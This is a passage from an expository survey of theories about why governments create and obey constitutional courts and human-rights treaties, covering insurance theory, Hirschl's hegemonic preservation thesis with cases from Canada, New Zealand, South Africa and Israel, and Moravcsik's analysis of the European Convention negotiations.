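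Federalist judges gave Jefferson's party little reason to value the courts. However, Levinson also points out that party competition was new in the United States and might not have lasted, so neither side could count on taking turns in power, and both manipulated the courts. Either the judges' bias or the immaturity of the party system could explain the Jeffersonians' attack on the courts.

The need for risk aversion appears to contradict Ginsburg's version of the insurance argument, which works for politicians who are indifferent to risk. Whether risk aversion is needed depends on what a court does. In the game, a party with even odds averages 0 per term without the court and 2 with it, so it gains whatever its attitude to risk. Such a gain is plausible if unchecked governments hurt their opponents more than they help themselves, as they probably do when they jail opponents.

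But suppose that the court only moves 4 from the government to the opposition, for payoffs of 6 and −6. The average is now 0 with or without the court, so a party indifferent to risk would give up nothing to keep it. A party that minds losses twice as much as it enjoys gains would experience −10 as −20 and −6 as −12. The court's protection is worth 8 to that party again, and the discount factors above still apply. Risk aversion therefore matters more when judges divide the ordinary spoils of office than when they prevent persecution.

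### Majorities with little to fear

If the theory is right, governments that feel secure should be the ones that attack courts. Levinson suggests two American examples. In the first, Republicans held a secure majority in Congress after the Civil War. In 1866 the Supreme Court held that the government could not try citizens in military courts where civilian courts were open. According to *Judicial Review, the Long-Run Game* (Houck 2014), Republicans expected a similar ruling in the case of William McCardle, a former Confederate soldier who had published articles opposing Reconstruction, the programme for remaking the defeated South. Congress passed a law taking such cases away from the Court.

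The other example is President Franklin Roosevelt's attempt in 1937 to add seats to the Supreme Court, which had struck down parts of his New Deal economic programme. This example supports the theory less clearly, because the plan failed even though his party dominated Congress. Some progressive Democrats defended the Court because they thought independent judges would also protect freedom of speech and religion. Senator Henry Ashurst said that even people who believed in Roosevelt feared some future president might suddenly enlarge the Court to suppress free speech.

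These Democrats reasoned as Stephenson's parties do, but their party had little reason to expect defeat soon. Either they looked unusually far ahead or they cared about more than protecting their party when it was next in opposition. The Court also stopped obstructing the New Deal, so Democrats gave up less by leaving it alone.

Levinson suggests that close competition between the parties in recent decades may have made American politicians more willing to accept the Court's authority. This hypothesis is based on one country's history. A later section covers the statistical tests, including Stephenson's.

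### How democratic decline can weaken a court

Courts often lose independence when democracy declines, and the decline may itself weaken a government's reasons to obey them. As elections become less competitive, the governing party expects to need the court less. Leaders who believe that they alone represent the people may find it especially damaging to let judges overrule them. The court may also become less useful to the opposition. For example, a ruling that reinstates a banned newspaper does little good if the government's allies have meanwhile bought the printing works.

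Each of these changes corresponds to one number in the game. The table starts from even odds and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Value of the court per later term | Discount factor needed for obedience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.67 |
| Governing party's chance of winning rises to 70 per cent | −0.4 | No discount factor is high enough |
| Obeying costs 6 instead of 4 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Protection in opposition is worth 5 instead of 8 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

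The routes can reinforce one another, and a government can create some of them itself. The game treats the chance of winning as fixed, but a government may win more often if it defies a ruling on election law. Suppose defiance raises its chance from 50 to 80 per cent. It gets 10 this term instead of 6, and in later terms it averages 6 without the court instead of 2 with it. Its rivals can still threaten to ignore the court when they return to office, but the threat no longer deters the government because they will seldom return. The arrangement is therefore weakest in election cases, even though the opposition may need the court most in those cases.

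### Other reasons to leave a court alone

Alternation in office is only one reason governments obey courts. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing*, lists protection for losing factions alongside public respect for courts and the belief that the rule of law helps the economy. Levinson asks how any institution can remain stable without an outside enforcer, and criticises lock-in theories for assuming the stability of courts, which they need to explain.

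Part of his answer is that rivals may prefer a settlement they dislike to no settlement. After the disputed US presidential election of 2000, each party wanted to win, but both also wanted the dispute to end peacefully with a single president. The Supreme Court's decision in *Bush v. Gore* provided a settlement. This motive does not depend on the parties taking turns in office, and it is strongest when continued conflict would be very harmful.

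People also invest in institutions, as lawyers do when they spend years learning to work through courts. The American bar mobilised to defend judicial independence in the New Deal period. Rulings can create defenders too. After *Baker v. Carr* opened the way for judges to order fairer electoral districts, incumbents whose seats were at risk attacked the Court, but politicians elected from the new districts had an interest in keeping them. But rulings can also create enemies, as *Roe v. Wade* did by helping to produce a powerful anti-abortion movement that made the choice of justices a political priority.

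These mechanisms could protect a single policy as well as a court. Levinson thinks institutions are often harder to overturn than single policies because each institution produces many decisions, and nobody can predict them all. In his analogy, members of a university faculty too divided to agree on any one appointment may still defer to an appointments committee, because the alternative is endless fighting and each faction expects to get some of the people it wants. A party may put up with a ruling it hates if it values the court's decisions as a whole. The argument is weaker when the losses become predictable, since a faction that loses every appointment has no reason to defer to the committee.

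Voters may also enforce obedience. *Court of Public Opinion* (Stephenson 2004) models voters who know less than the government about whether a law is good for them. They may treat a court's objection as a warning, and they will punish a government that overrides it if the court's opposition is a more reliable guide than the government's support. Because voters make the government obey, obedience does not depend on the opposition's promise to behave well in office. Levinson notes that theories in which courts alert the public to abuses fit cases where officials have harmed the public, but that much constitutional law protects minorities from the majority, which may be glad to see a ruling ignored.

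Public support may also grow with time. Houck argues that the US Supreme Court persuaded the public that certain questions are legal rather than political, then gradually widened that category by deciding new kinds of cases. When voters regard a question as legal, politicians who attack a ruling on it face a stronger backlash, which gives the judges more freedom in later cases.

Close elections and strong courts could go together even if parties do not obey out of fear of losing. In Boston's model, in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, competition for seats makes it harder for legislators to enact their programmes, regardless of how likely the government is to change. Courts are also more likely to intervene when the legislature is split among many parties. In Stephenson's account the government could defy the court but prefers not to, while in Boston's the courts gain freedom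 because the legislature struggles to act. Telling the two accounts apart would require cases where a united majority expects to lose, or where a divided legislature faces no prospect of a change of government.

### Creating a court and keeping one

The repeated game better explains why a court survives than why anyone creates it. If the parties are patient and equally likely to win, they can go on obeying the court indefinitely. They can also go on ignoring it indefinitely, because a party that expects its rival to ignore the court gains nothing by obeying alone. The payoffs do not determine which pattern a country starts with. A negotiated constitution may help by giving both parties a reason to expect obedience from the beginning.

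Agreeing to a court is also easier than obeying one. Before the first election neither party is in office, so neither has to give up 4 immediately. Suppose one party has a 60 per cent chance of winning each election and both have a discount factor of 0.7. If both expected the court to be obeyed, it would be worth 0.8 per term to the stronger party and 3.2 to the weaker, and both would vote for it. Yet the stronger party would disobey as soon as it won, because at those odds it would obey only if its discount factor were at least 5/6. Drafters who foresaw this would see little value in the court, but others might create one that fails at its first serious test.

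The evenly matched factions that drafted South Korea's 1987 constitution had good reason to create a court and to expect it to be obeyed. The United States offers a better example of a court that has survived without an insurance bargain at the start. Houck points out that the Constitution nowhere defines the power of judicial review, and that the founders did not intend the judiciary to have such a prominent role in policy. Alternation in office may help explain why American politicians now accept the Court's rulings, but the founders could not have designed the Court to protect organised parties, which did not yet exist.

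## Courts as a means for declining elites to keep their policies in force

Using a court as insurance makes sense for a party that expects to govern again, but some groups that created courts had little hope of that. New voters or a changing population were steadily reducing their share of parliament, and they wanted judges who would keep their policies in force after their supporters became a minority.

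The political scientist Ran Hirschl built his theory of hegemonic preservation on the idea that declining elites use courts to keep their policies in force. *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization* (Hirschl 2000) applies the theory to Canada, New Zealand, Israel and South Africa. *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* (Hirschl 2004) compares it with rival theories, including insurance theory.

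In Hirschl's account, politicians, business leaders and senior judges cooperate to move decisions from parliament to the courts. The politicians represent an established elite, typically urban professionals, lawyers and managers who favour open markets and individual liberty. They act when groups that used to have little influence start winning seats. Business leaders join them because constitutional rights mostly restrain the state, so firms can use rights to property and occupation against regulation and collective bargaining. The judges gain influence at home and prestige abroad.

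Business leaders and judges would welcome stronger courts at almost any time, so their support cannot explain why a country strengthens them when it does. Politicians have the most to lose from a strong court, and Hirschl treats their shift to supporting one as the decisive event. He expects this shift under three conditions. The public must regard judges as impartial, the elite must largely control judicial appointments, and the court's rulings must predictably match the elite's preferences.

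Timing is also Hirschl's main objection to more flattering explanations. If countries adopt bills of rights because they learned from the Second World War to fear majorities, it is hard to see why Canada waited until 1982 and Israel until 1992. He adds that Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands protected individual freedom well with little enthusiasm for judicial review.

### Canada, New Zealand and South Africa

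When a dictatorship falls, a country may get elections, a market economy and a constitutional court within a few years, so it is hard to tell which change led to the court. In *Hegemonic Preservation in Action?* (2004), a paper on the proposed European Union constitution, Hirschl argues that political motives are easier to isolate when reforms happen without a change of regime. Three of his cases, Canada, New Zealand and Israel, were established democracies with a tradition of parliamentary supremacy. South Africa was not an established democracy, and Hirschl included it as a hard case because its bill of rights accompanied the end of white rule and looks like a victory for the oppressed.

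In Canada, Quebec's separatists were the chief threat to the English-speaking, business-oriented elite that wanted to hold the federation together. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau promoted the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1982. It gave many English-speaking families who moved to Quebec a right to English schooling, contrary to a Quebec law that steered children into French schools. Legislatures can override many Charter rights for five years at a time, but not this one. The federal government appoints the Supreme Court's judges, as Hirschl's theory requires.

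This is good evidence that the Charter had a political purpose, but weaker evidence of an elite binding its successors. Trudeau's party was in power in Ottawa, and its opponent was a provincial government already in office. His situation resembled that of the American presidents who relied on the Supreme Court to overcome resistant states. Business groups also wanted a right to property, but public opposition kept it out of the Charter.

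Between 1984 and 1994, New Zealand's governments turned a welfare state into one of the world's most market-oriented economies. Over the same period, the Maori, the country's indigenous people, gained seats and became more politically assertive. In Hirschl's account, the politicians and business leaders behind the market reforms supported the Bill of Rights Act of 1990 to protect their policies from future majorities.

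New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act was poorly suited to keeping a declining elite's policies in force. It does not allow judges to strike down statutes, it contains no general right to property, and parliament can repeal it like any other law. New Zealand is the weakest of the four cases, because an elite that feared losing its majority would have wanted protection that a new majority could not remove so easily.

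The evidence of motive is much clearer in South Africa. The National Party, which governed for the white minority under apartheid, had long rejected judicial review. A 1958 act barred courts from questioning the validity of any law parliament passed, and as late as 1984 the party held that a bill of rights was incompatible with Afrikaner tradition. In April 1986, as it became clear that repression could not preserve apartheid, the justice minister asked the country's Law Commission to study "group and human rights". The commission, which had no black members, recommended an entrenched bill of rights in 1989 and warned against the dictatorship of a democratic majority. By 1993 the party had published its own draft bill of rights.

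The draft protected people only against the state, so an employee could not have used it to sue an employer. During the negotiations the party sought the strongest possible protection for property and the narrowest for strikes and unions. It won a property clause that limited how far a government led by the African National Congress (ANC) could redistribute land. Its chief negotiator, Roelf Meyer, later said "we got what we wanted" about the constitutional court and the individual rights.

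The ANC accepted these limits even though it was certain to win the first election. Hirschl suggests that it wanted to reassure investors and prevent capital from leaving the country. If so, the constitution was partly a way for the incoming government to bind itself, as well as a way for the outgoing one to lock in its policies.

Britain had done something similar when it left its African colonies. It would not incorporate the European Convention on Human Rights into its own law, but it promoted the same rights in the constitutions of countries about to become independent, including Nigeria and Kenya. Hirschl argues that the aim was to protect white settlers, foreign investors and the urban elite from the new majorities. Insurance in the usual sense cannot explain Britain's role, because British officials were not going to alternate in office with African parties.

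### Neutral protection or a lasting advantage

Hirschl accepts that the insurance theory explains many courts created during a transition to democracy. In the 1970s no single party dominated the transitions in Spain and Portugal, and both countries adopted strong constitutional review. Greece, where one party held more than 70 per cent of the seats, did not adopt it. But Hirschl objects that the theory reduces politics to competition between parties and overlooks conflicts between social groups, such as secular and religious citizens.

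A court created as insurance treats its founders and their rivals alike, whereas under hegemonic preservation it favours the founders whoever governs. Friendly judges seldom block the founders' policies, so the founders face little or no constraint while in office. Their rivals lose cases when they govern and get little help from the court in opposition.

Both theories assume that founders fear defeat, so that fear cannot distinguish them, and Ginsburg's inequality even allows for friendly judges. The theories differ on how founders expect the judges to treat the founders' opponents. The best evidence is therefore who chooses the judges and whether those opponents can also win important cases.

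By this standard, South Africa fits the insurance theory better than Hirschl's account suggests. The National Party wanted to protect white privilege, but it could not fill the new court with sympathisers because President Nelson Mandela appointed the first judges, including Albie Sachs, a veteran ANC activist. The party obtained written guarantees and judges it had reason to think would apply them fairly. That is about the best a group facing permanent defeat can get without control of appointments.

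A court that favours one side is also harder to preserve, as the Federalists found when Jefferson's party attacked their judges. Sapir (2009), in *Constitutional revolutions*, makes the related objection that politicians in most countries influence the choice of judges. The new majority will therefore eventually appoint its own, and a declining elite that has strengthened the court may then see its opponents control it. Hirschl's theory should work best where the elite can keep control of appointments after losing control of parliament. Israel was one of the few countries where this seemed possible.

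### What Israel's parliament did in 1992

Israel's 1948 declaration of independence promised a constitution, but the country never adopted one as a single document. The dominant party, Mapai, and its leader, David Ben-Gurion, did not want limits on their power, while the opposition generally did. In 1950 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, decided to write a constitution in stages, as a series of "Basic Laws". For four decades these laws dealt almost entirely with the structure of government, and every attempt to pass a bill of rights failed.

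In March 1992 the Knesset passed two Basic Laws on rights, one protecting freedom of occupation and the other protecting property, liberty, dignity, privacy and the freedom to enter and leave the country. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that these laws allowed it to strike down ordinary legislation, and it had done so five times by the time Sapir wrote.

Hirschl sees the reform as the work of Israel's secular middle class, largely Jews of European origin, who were losing ground in the Knesset to religious parties and to parties representing Jews from the Middle East and North Africa. The reform had supporters in the governing Likud, in Labour, the main opposition party, and in Meretz, a smaller party of the left. Hirschl argues that competition between parties cannot explain why these rivals worked together.

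This argument is weak, because the insurance theory predicts cooperation between rivals who may each lose the next election, such as the three factions that drafted South Korea's constitution. Labour lost power in 1977 after governing since independence, and from then on no Israeli party could count on staying in office. Sapir thinks this uncertainty made governing parties less opposed to a constitution. But a stronger court takes power from the Knesset whichever parties control it, and Sapir uses the decline of the old elite to explain why many members were still willing to weaken their own institution.

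The way Israel chose its judges supports Hirschl better. Three sitting Supreme Court justices served on the committee that appointed new ones, and by established practice nobody joined the court without their approval. The court had traditionally reflected the values of the old elite, and this method let it keep doing so. Neither Likud nor Labour could pack the court, so the court offered both parties fairly neutral protection against each other. It was much less neutral between secular and religious Israelis. But the method was already decades old in 1992, so it shows that the reformers had reason to trust the judges, not that they designed the court to favour themselves.

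The rights listed in the Basic Laws are better evidence of what the sponsors could get through the Knesset than of what they wanted, because the sponsors left out the most disputed rights to make the laws acceptable to religious members. The laws protected property and freedom of occupation, which suited business, as Hirschl would expect. But they did not mention freedom of expression or equality, which a party preparing for opposition should especially want, or freedom of religion, which secular Israelis worried about religious legislation had good reason to want.

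The religious parties' conduct is a problem for Hirschl's argument. The National Religious Party supported the 1992 legislation, although it belonged to the side the court was supposedly meant to restrain. Its leader, Yitzhak Levi, apparently knew that judges might review statutes. He said he had proposed adding the principles of the declaration of independence so that the court could not strike down the Law of Return, which gives Jews a right to Israeli citizenship. He may have believed that the compromises had made the laws safe.

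Many other members may not have realised that they were voting on judicial review. Uriel Lynn, who chaired the committee responsible for the laws, told the Knesset, "We are not shifting the weight to the Supreme Court." In a parliament of 120, the law on dignity and liberty passed by 32 votes to 21 with one abstention, and the press hardly noticed. Haim Ramon, who had led Labour's members at the time, said in 1998 that neither he nor even Amnon Rubinstein, the law's sponsor, had imagined how the court would interpret it. Rubinstein, however, insists that members knew the court would be able to review legislation.

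Sapir concludes that the sponsors' ambiguity, the compromises, public distrust of politicians, electoral uncertainty and the old elite's fears all contributed. This is plausible, but it means both theories explain less than they set out to. The insurance and hegemonic preservation theories explain courts by what politicians intended, and many of these politicians do not seem to have intended a powerful court. Hirschl can reply that judges were always part of the coalition he describes. But he also holds that politicians are the driving force, and in Israel the judges themselves did much to make the court powerful.

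Better evidence would come from the members' private calculations. If they wanted insurance, support for the laws should have been strongest in parties that expected to go into opposition, whether secular or religious. If they wanted to preserve the old elite's influence, secular members should have supported the laws even when their party felt safe, and cared more about keeping the method of appointing judges than about adding new rights.

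### The struggle over Israel's judges

If an elite values such a court because it controls appointments, we should expect its opponents to try to take that control away, as they have in Israel. A change in 2008 required seven of the nine members of the committee that selects judges to approve a new Supreme Court justice. This gave the three judges on the committee a formal veto, but it also let three politicians block a candidate. Rosenthal, Barzilai and Meydani (2021), in *Judicial Review in a Defective Democracy*, studied the court's rulings on petitions against the government. They found that reformers who had sought more restrained judges since 2008 reduced the number of decisions in favour of petitioners. They attribute the later weakening of this trend to established legal conventions in particular areas of policy.

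In January 2023 a new coalition of Likud and religious parties announced a much larger overhaul. Justice Minister Yariv Levin proposed to give the government control of judicial appointments and to let a bare majority of the Knesset override the Supreme Court. Mass protests followed. In July the Knesset passed one part of the plan, an amendment to a Basic Law that stopped judges from overturning government decisions they found unreasonable. On 1 January 2024 the court struck down the amendment by eight votes to seven.

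The coalition then returned to judicial appointments. A March 2025 law, due to take effect after the next election, will let the coalition and the opposition each choose one of the two lawyers on the committee that selects judges. Representatives of the bar association previously held those two seats. A new Supreme Court justice will need a majority that includes at least one representative of each side, and the judges on the committee will lose their veto. Opposition parties boycotted the final vote on the law. According to Versteeg, Israel's courts had successfully pushed back against the government by July 2026, but attempts to change appointments and limit judicial review continued.

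Likud politicians helped pass the laws of 1992, but Likud led the attack on the court in 2023. The insurance theory can explain this reversal, because the party had governed for most of the years between and may have come to see the court mainly as an obstacle. Hirschl's theory can also explain it, because Likud now depended on religious parties that had never seen the court as theirs.

The 2025 law gives some support to Hirschl's reading. It ends the judges' influence over who joins them, but it also lets the opposition block a nominee, which a government that only wanted to escape restraint would not want. However, the coalition had asked for full control in 2023 and accepted less only after the protests, so the concession to the opposition may reflect the strength of the protests more than the coalition's aims.

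### Whether these courts are undemocratic

Hirschl concludes that forces "antithetical to democratic governance" drive hegemonic preservation. He sees it as part of a wider shift of power from elected bodies to courts, independent central banks and international trade organisations, and points out that this shift happened as previously excluded groups were finally gaining influence through elections. Ginsburg, by contrast, regards the spread of judicial review as a by-product of democratisation.

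The disagreement is partly about what to compare a new court with. Canada, New Zealand and Israel already had free elections, so any power their judges gained came from elected politicians. South Africa's property clause also restricted the majority, but most South Africans had previously been unable to vote for parliament. If the clause helped persuade the white minority to give up power peacefully, the settlement as a whole greatly increased the majority's control over government.

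Hirschl also judges courts by their results. In *Towards Juristocracy*, he found that 80 to 90 per cent of rights cases in the highest courts of the four countries he studied concerned freedom from interference, such as the rights of criminal suspects. Claims to housing, health care or the right to strike were rarer and usually less successful. Inequality rose in Canada, New Zealand and Israel after they adopted their bills of rights, and it hardly changed in South Africa.

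The figures on inequality are poor evidence against courts. All four countries were opening their economies to global markets around the same time, and inequality also rose sharply in Britain during the 1980s, before it had a modern bill of rights. McClain and Fleming (2005), in *Constitutionalism, Judicial Review, and Progressive Change*, suggest that Hirschl may be blaming courts for the effects of free-market ideas that were spreading everywhere. They add that the American scholars who most admire judicial review never expected it to redistribute wealth. Several argue that a constitution can oblige legislatures to provide welfare even if courts cannot enforce the obligation.

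McClain and Fleming also object that Hirschl looks mainly at judges and economic outcomes. South Africa's constitution set up a commission to promote gender equality, and its guarantee of freedom from private as well as public violence led to legislation against domestic abuse. In a divorce case, Canada's Supreme Court took account of the poverty many women face when a marriage ends, although the Charter did not directly govern the case. If progress includes a fairer distribution of power within families, the record is better than Hirschl allows.

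Women's organisations also helped to write the equality provisions in both countries. They were not among Hirschl's three groups, so his account of the founders is incomplete. But their success does not refute him, because he accepts that many groups demand constitutional change and argues that such demands fail unless the elites also expect to benefit.

Whether Israel's court seems to have protected a secular elite depends on which conflict one considers. Hirschl cites rulings against religious authorities, including one that ended the exclusion of women from local religious councils, as evidence that it did. McClain and Fleming reply that the same rulings advanced women's equality. They examine the case of the Women of the Wall, a group that wanted to pray aloud from the Torah at Jerusalem's Western Wall. Many of the women were observant, and secular Israelis gave them little support, so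 the case does not fit well with the idea of a secular elite using friendly judges.

The court eventually recognised the women's right to pray in their own way but sent them to a nearby site, which they regarded as a defeat. Hirschl would prefer public debate to settle such questions. But the women had little reason to expect better treatment from the Knesset, where one proposal would have punished them with up to seven years in prison.

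The founders' motives do not settle how a court should be judged. A property clause written to protect white wealth can also protect a poor family from arbitrary eviction, and judges chosen by an old elite may defend people whom that elite ignores. A court founded by idealists, meanwhile, can obstruct elected governments without good reason.

The founders' motives can suggest where to look for bias. If an elite created a court to keep its policies in force, the method of appointing judges and the list of protected rights deserve particular suspicion, but whether the court is biased depends on how its judges behave. Turkey's constitutional court, which Hirschl describes as a guardian of secular rule, dissolved the country's main Islamic party in 1998. In 2001 it dissolved that party's successor, then the largest opposition party, with 103 of parliament's 550 seats. These rulings took away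 representatives whom voters had chosen, and would be hard to defend as democratic even if the court's founders had the best of motives.

It also matters whether a majority can check the judges. Canadian legislatures can override many Charter rulings openly and for a limited time. Israel's judges claimed the power to strike down laws after a Knesset vote in which many members may not have known they were granting it, and the judges had an effective veto over new appointments to their court. One can object to this on democratic grounds without accepting Hirschl's account of why the Knesset passed the Basic Laws. But the objection does not justify letting the governing coalition control the court, because religious and secular Israelis would each lose the protection of independent judges whenever their opponents governed.

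## Human-rights treaties as a means for new democracies to bind their successors

Israel's governing coalition could change how the country chose its judges because Israeli law set the method. No single government can change how judges are chosen for an international court, where most of them come from other countries. Politicians who doubt that a domestic court would survive their successors may therefore prefer an international one.

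Human-rights treaties are harder to explain than most other treaties. If France cuts a tariff, German exporters sell more, so Germany has a reason to cut its own tariffs in return and to complain if France cheats. But Germans gain very little if France stops mistreating its prisoners. States that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights can bring cases against one another, but they almost never do. The complaints come from individuals, usually against their own governments, and some challenge laws that a democratic parliament properly passed. *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (Moravcsik 2000) tries to explain why any government would agree to this.

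### Weighing the sovereignty cost

The sovereignty cost of a treaty is the freedom of action a government gives up by accepting an international court or committee. Moravcsik expects a government to give up more freedom this way than by accepting a court at home. Ideas about rights differ more between countries than within them, and judges who serve a dozen countries have to develop common rules that override some local practices.

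In return, the government gets some protection against a future dictatorship. The threat may come from the army, or from a party that wins office and destroys democracy from within, as happened in Italy and Germany between the wars. Moravcsik argues that a government will join when reducing uncertainty about the country's political future is worth more to it than the sovereignty it gives up.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining the treaty means a loss of sovereignty worth 1, that a return to dictatorship would be a loss of 100 for today's democrats, and that the treaty would prevent one such return in ten. A democracy with a 20 per cent risk of dictatorship gains 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, which is more than it loses, so it should join. A democracy with a 1 per cent risk gains only 0.1, so it should stay out, even though its loss of sovereignty would be no greater. A dictator gains nothing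 and loses more than either democracy, because the court would condemn the methods that keep him in power.

Support for binding human-rights treaties should therefore be strongest among new democracies and weak among dictatorships and old democracies. Old democracies may still want their neighbours to join, because they regard stable democracies as less likely to start wars. Moravcsik expects them to favour declarations, and courts that other states can choose to accept, but to resist binding obligations on themselves.

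Two other explanations predict nearly the opposite of Moravcsik's. If great powers force their values on weaker states, the United States and Britain should have led the demand for binding treaties while small states resisted. If human rights spread because campaigners and governments persuade others of their worth, the countries with the longest democratic traditions should have led. Both imply that Britain was likely to champion a human-rights court, not oppose it as Moravcsik's explanation would suggest.

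### Who wanted a binding court in 1950

Moravcsik tested these predictions on the negotiations over the European Convention. Ten states had founded the Council of Europe in May 1949. Members of national parliaments, including some from opposition parties, sat in its Consultative Assembly, while governments controlled its Committee of Ministers. In September 1949 the Assembly called for a convention with a commission to screen complaints and a court to decide them. The governments spent the next year revising the plan and signed the Convention in Rome on 4 November 1950.

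Moravcsik counted a government as a supporter only if it wanted both compulsory jurisdiction and mandatory individual petition. Compulsory jurisdiction requires every member state to accept the court's authority, so none can refuse to be judged. Mandatory individual petition requires every member to let private people and groups file complaints, which would otherwise depend on foreign governments that seldom make them. He sorted the countries by how long they had been continuously democratic.

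| Type of government | Wanted both to be mandatory | Opposed one or both |
|---|---|---|
| Established democracy (since before 1920) | Belgium | Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| New democracy (since a date between 1920 and 1950) | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Not yet a stable democracy | None | Greece, Turkey |

All six new democracies supported binding enforcement. Belgium was the only established democracy to join them, and according to Moravcsik it hesitated at first. Luxembourg abstained on some questions instead of opposing them.

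The supporters did not get what they wanted. Sweden proposed a compromise that made the court's jurisdiction optional, and Britain insisted that individual petition be optional too. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told his negotiators to veto a mandatory right of petition even if Britain stood alone.

Moravcsik found no sign that a great power used threats or rewards to obtain a stronger treaty. The United States took no part, and Britain pushed for a weaker one. Simpson (2001) argues in *Britain and the European Convention* that the other governments knew they needed Britain's consent for a convention. Power thus helps explain why the treaty was weak, but not why some governments wanted a strong one.

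### Speeches and confidential papers

The speeches in the Assembly mostly fit Moravcsik's account. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's chief French advocate there, was a former minister who had helped to organise the Resistance. He named fascism, Hitlerism and communism as the main dangers to democracy, at a time when the Communist Party had more voters than any other party in France. He also warned of the temptation to exchange freedom "for a little more bread". An Italian delegate, Benvenuti, argued that countries where democracy was not yet firmly established especially needed to stop totalitarian movements.

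In Britain, by contrast, officials and ministers worried privately about small inconveniences. One fear, recorded in a ministerial brief, was that individual petition would invite "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type" to bring cases. The Lord Chancellor, William Jowitt, complained that judges might no longer be able to jail litigants who threw eggs at them. Yet the Foreign Office told the Cabinet that the convention matched existing British law in all but a few trivial respects.

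Moravcsik argues that Britain expected no benefit from the convention, so even a small drawback was too much. French and Italian politicians also had colonies or economic controls to protect, but they thought extremists might take power, whereas British ministers thought only that extremists might sue. The ministers still signed, mainly because they hoped the convention would strengthen democracy on the Continent against communism.

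Moravcsik's account is persuasive about Britain, but Britain opposed a binding treaty, and it was the only country whose confidential records he could use. For the new democracies he relied on public speeches, mostly by members of parliament who did not speak for their governments. He himself warns that public statements may not reflect real motives. Simpson describes the French government as less keen on the treaty than Teitgen was, anxious to please French supporters of a federal Europe but not eager for a treaty that might cause it trouble.

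### How much fifteen countries can show

The pattern is very unlikely to be an accident. If one drew seven supporters at random from the fifteen countries, all six new democracies would be among them about once in 700 draws. But this calculation assumes that the countries decided independently, and they did not. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have similar institutions and often act together, so their three votes may amount to little more than one. With so few cases, other differences between the countries could also explain the pattern. Moravcsik rules out several of them, including the possession of colonies, since the colonial powers were divided. Britain and the Netherlands opposed binding enforcement, while France and Belgium supported it.

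Two of the six new democracies had no vote in the talks. West Germany took part without voting rights. Austria joined the Council of Europe only in 1956, and Simpson leaves it out of his list of negotiating states. Excluding these two raises the probability that the pattern arose by chance to about one in 140, which is still low.

More importantly, Moravcsik's notes show the split in the table only for compulsory jurisdiction. On individual petition, he names only Britain, Greece and perhaps the Netherlands as especially sceptical, and Simpson reports that only Britain and Greece opposed it when senior officials met in June 1950. Denmark, Norway and Sweden therefore count as opponents because of their position on the court. Simpson also found less support for the court at an earlier stage, when legal experts from the member states discussed it and only those from France, Italy, Belgium and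 Ireland were in favour. Most of the experts spoke for themselves, however, so their governments may have disagreed.

The age of a democracy is also an imperfect measure of the danger it faces. Ireland had been democratic since 1922 and Iceland had governed itself for decades, and neither had a fascist or communist movement close to taking power. They count as new because of the cut-off date but lacked the motive that Moravcsik attributes to new democracies. France had the motive but could be called an old democracy, since it had been a parliamentary republic from the 1870s until the Vichy regime of 1940. If France were moved to the established group, all five remaining new democracies would still be in favour, and six of the eight established ones would be against.

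Governments' actions after signing fit the theory less well. Sweden ratified the convention and accepted individual petition in 1952, the first state to do both, and Denmark followed in 1953. France did not ratify until 1974. A treaty can protect a country only after it has joined, so a French government that urgently wanted protection from the Communists should not have waited. The delay suggests that France's support for a strong court in 1950 was partly a gesture.

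Moravcsik also looks beyond Europe, to the United Nations' discussions of a covenant on civil and political rights in the early 1950s. The United States and Britain sided with the Soviet Union, China, South Africa and Iran against compulsory enforcement, while newer democracies in Europe, Latin America and Asia supported it. He offers this as suggestive evidence, not a full test.

Simpson gives a more local explanation for American reluctance. Senator John Bricker campaigned to stop treaties from expanding the powers of Congress at the expense of the states. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, promised the Senate that it would receive no human-rights convention, because he wanted to protect the executive's freedom to make other treaties. Moravcsik replies that every old democracy has such objections, and that they prevail because an old democracy has nothing to gain from joining.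 The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute with evidence from a single country, since almost any refusal will have a local reason. Statistical tests on many countries, which a later section covers, are more informative.

### How an outside body could restrain a later government

Parties that take turns in power may obey a court because they expect to need it in opposition. A dictator who has abolished elections has no such expectation, so a treaty body must restrain him in other ways.

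A new ruler may be unable to control the judges of an international court. He can dismiss judges at home or pack their court, but he cannot remove the international court's foreign members. The governments negotiating the European Convention understood that appointments mattered. Those that favoured strong enforcement wanted the court to nominate the members of the commission that would screen complaints, while the sceptics wanted the Committee of Ministers to do so.

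Foreign judges have no police, however, so their rulings matter only if someone acts on them. *Explaining the Emergence of Human Rights Regimes* (Moravcsik 1998), an earlier version of the argument, suggests that an outside ruling makes an abuse more visible and helps rally opposition at home and perhaps abroad. A domestic court's ruling can do this too, but a ruling by judges with no stake in the country's politics is harder to dismiss as partisan. Most participants in the negotiations expected such domestic pressure to do more than foreign intervention. British officials also expected it, and feared that groups at home would use the convention against them.

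Teitgen asked whether fascism would have triumphed if the murder of Giacomo Matteotti, an Italian socialist killed by fascists in 1924, had led to an international trial. The murder caused a political crisis, which Mussolini survived partly because the king kept him in office. An international verdict might have persuaded the king or Mussolini's conservative allies to abandon him. It might also have let Mussolini present himself as Italy's defender against foreign judges.

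A government that defies a treaty body may also lose trade, aid or allies. Moravcsik's clearest example is the North American Free Trade Area. Mexico received few economic concessions for joining, but membership made it costly for a later government to reverse the country's market reforms. Human-rights treaties lack such a built-in penalty because other states lose little when a government mistreats its own people. One German delegate proposed a treaty obliging members to come to each other's aid, apparently by force, if freedom was in danger, but the European Convention contains no such duty.

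Parliaments generally approve treaties by simple majority, as Moravcsik points out, rather than by the supermajorities that entrench a constitution. A slim majority of democrats can therefore join without their opponents' consent, but a slim majority of their opponents may later be able to leave. The convention lets members withdraw after giving notice, a provision Britain requested, and a state could accept individual petition for a limited period and then let its acceptance lapse. Moravcsik argues that would-be dictators depend on force more than on votes, so a voting rule would not stop them anyway. This is true of a general planning a coup, but less true of a party that wins an election and then dismantles democracy by passing laws. The treaty protects against such a party by making it politically damaging to leave.

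### Protection from elected governments

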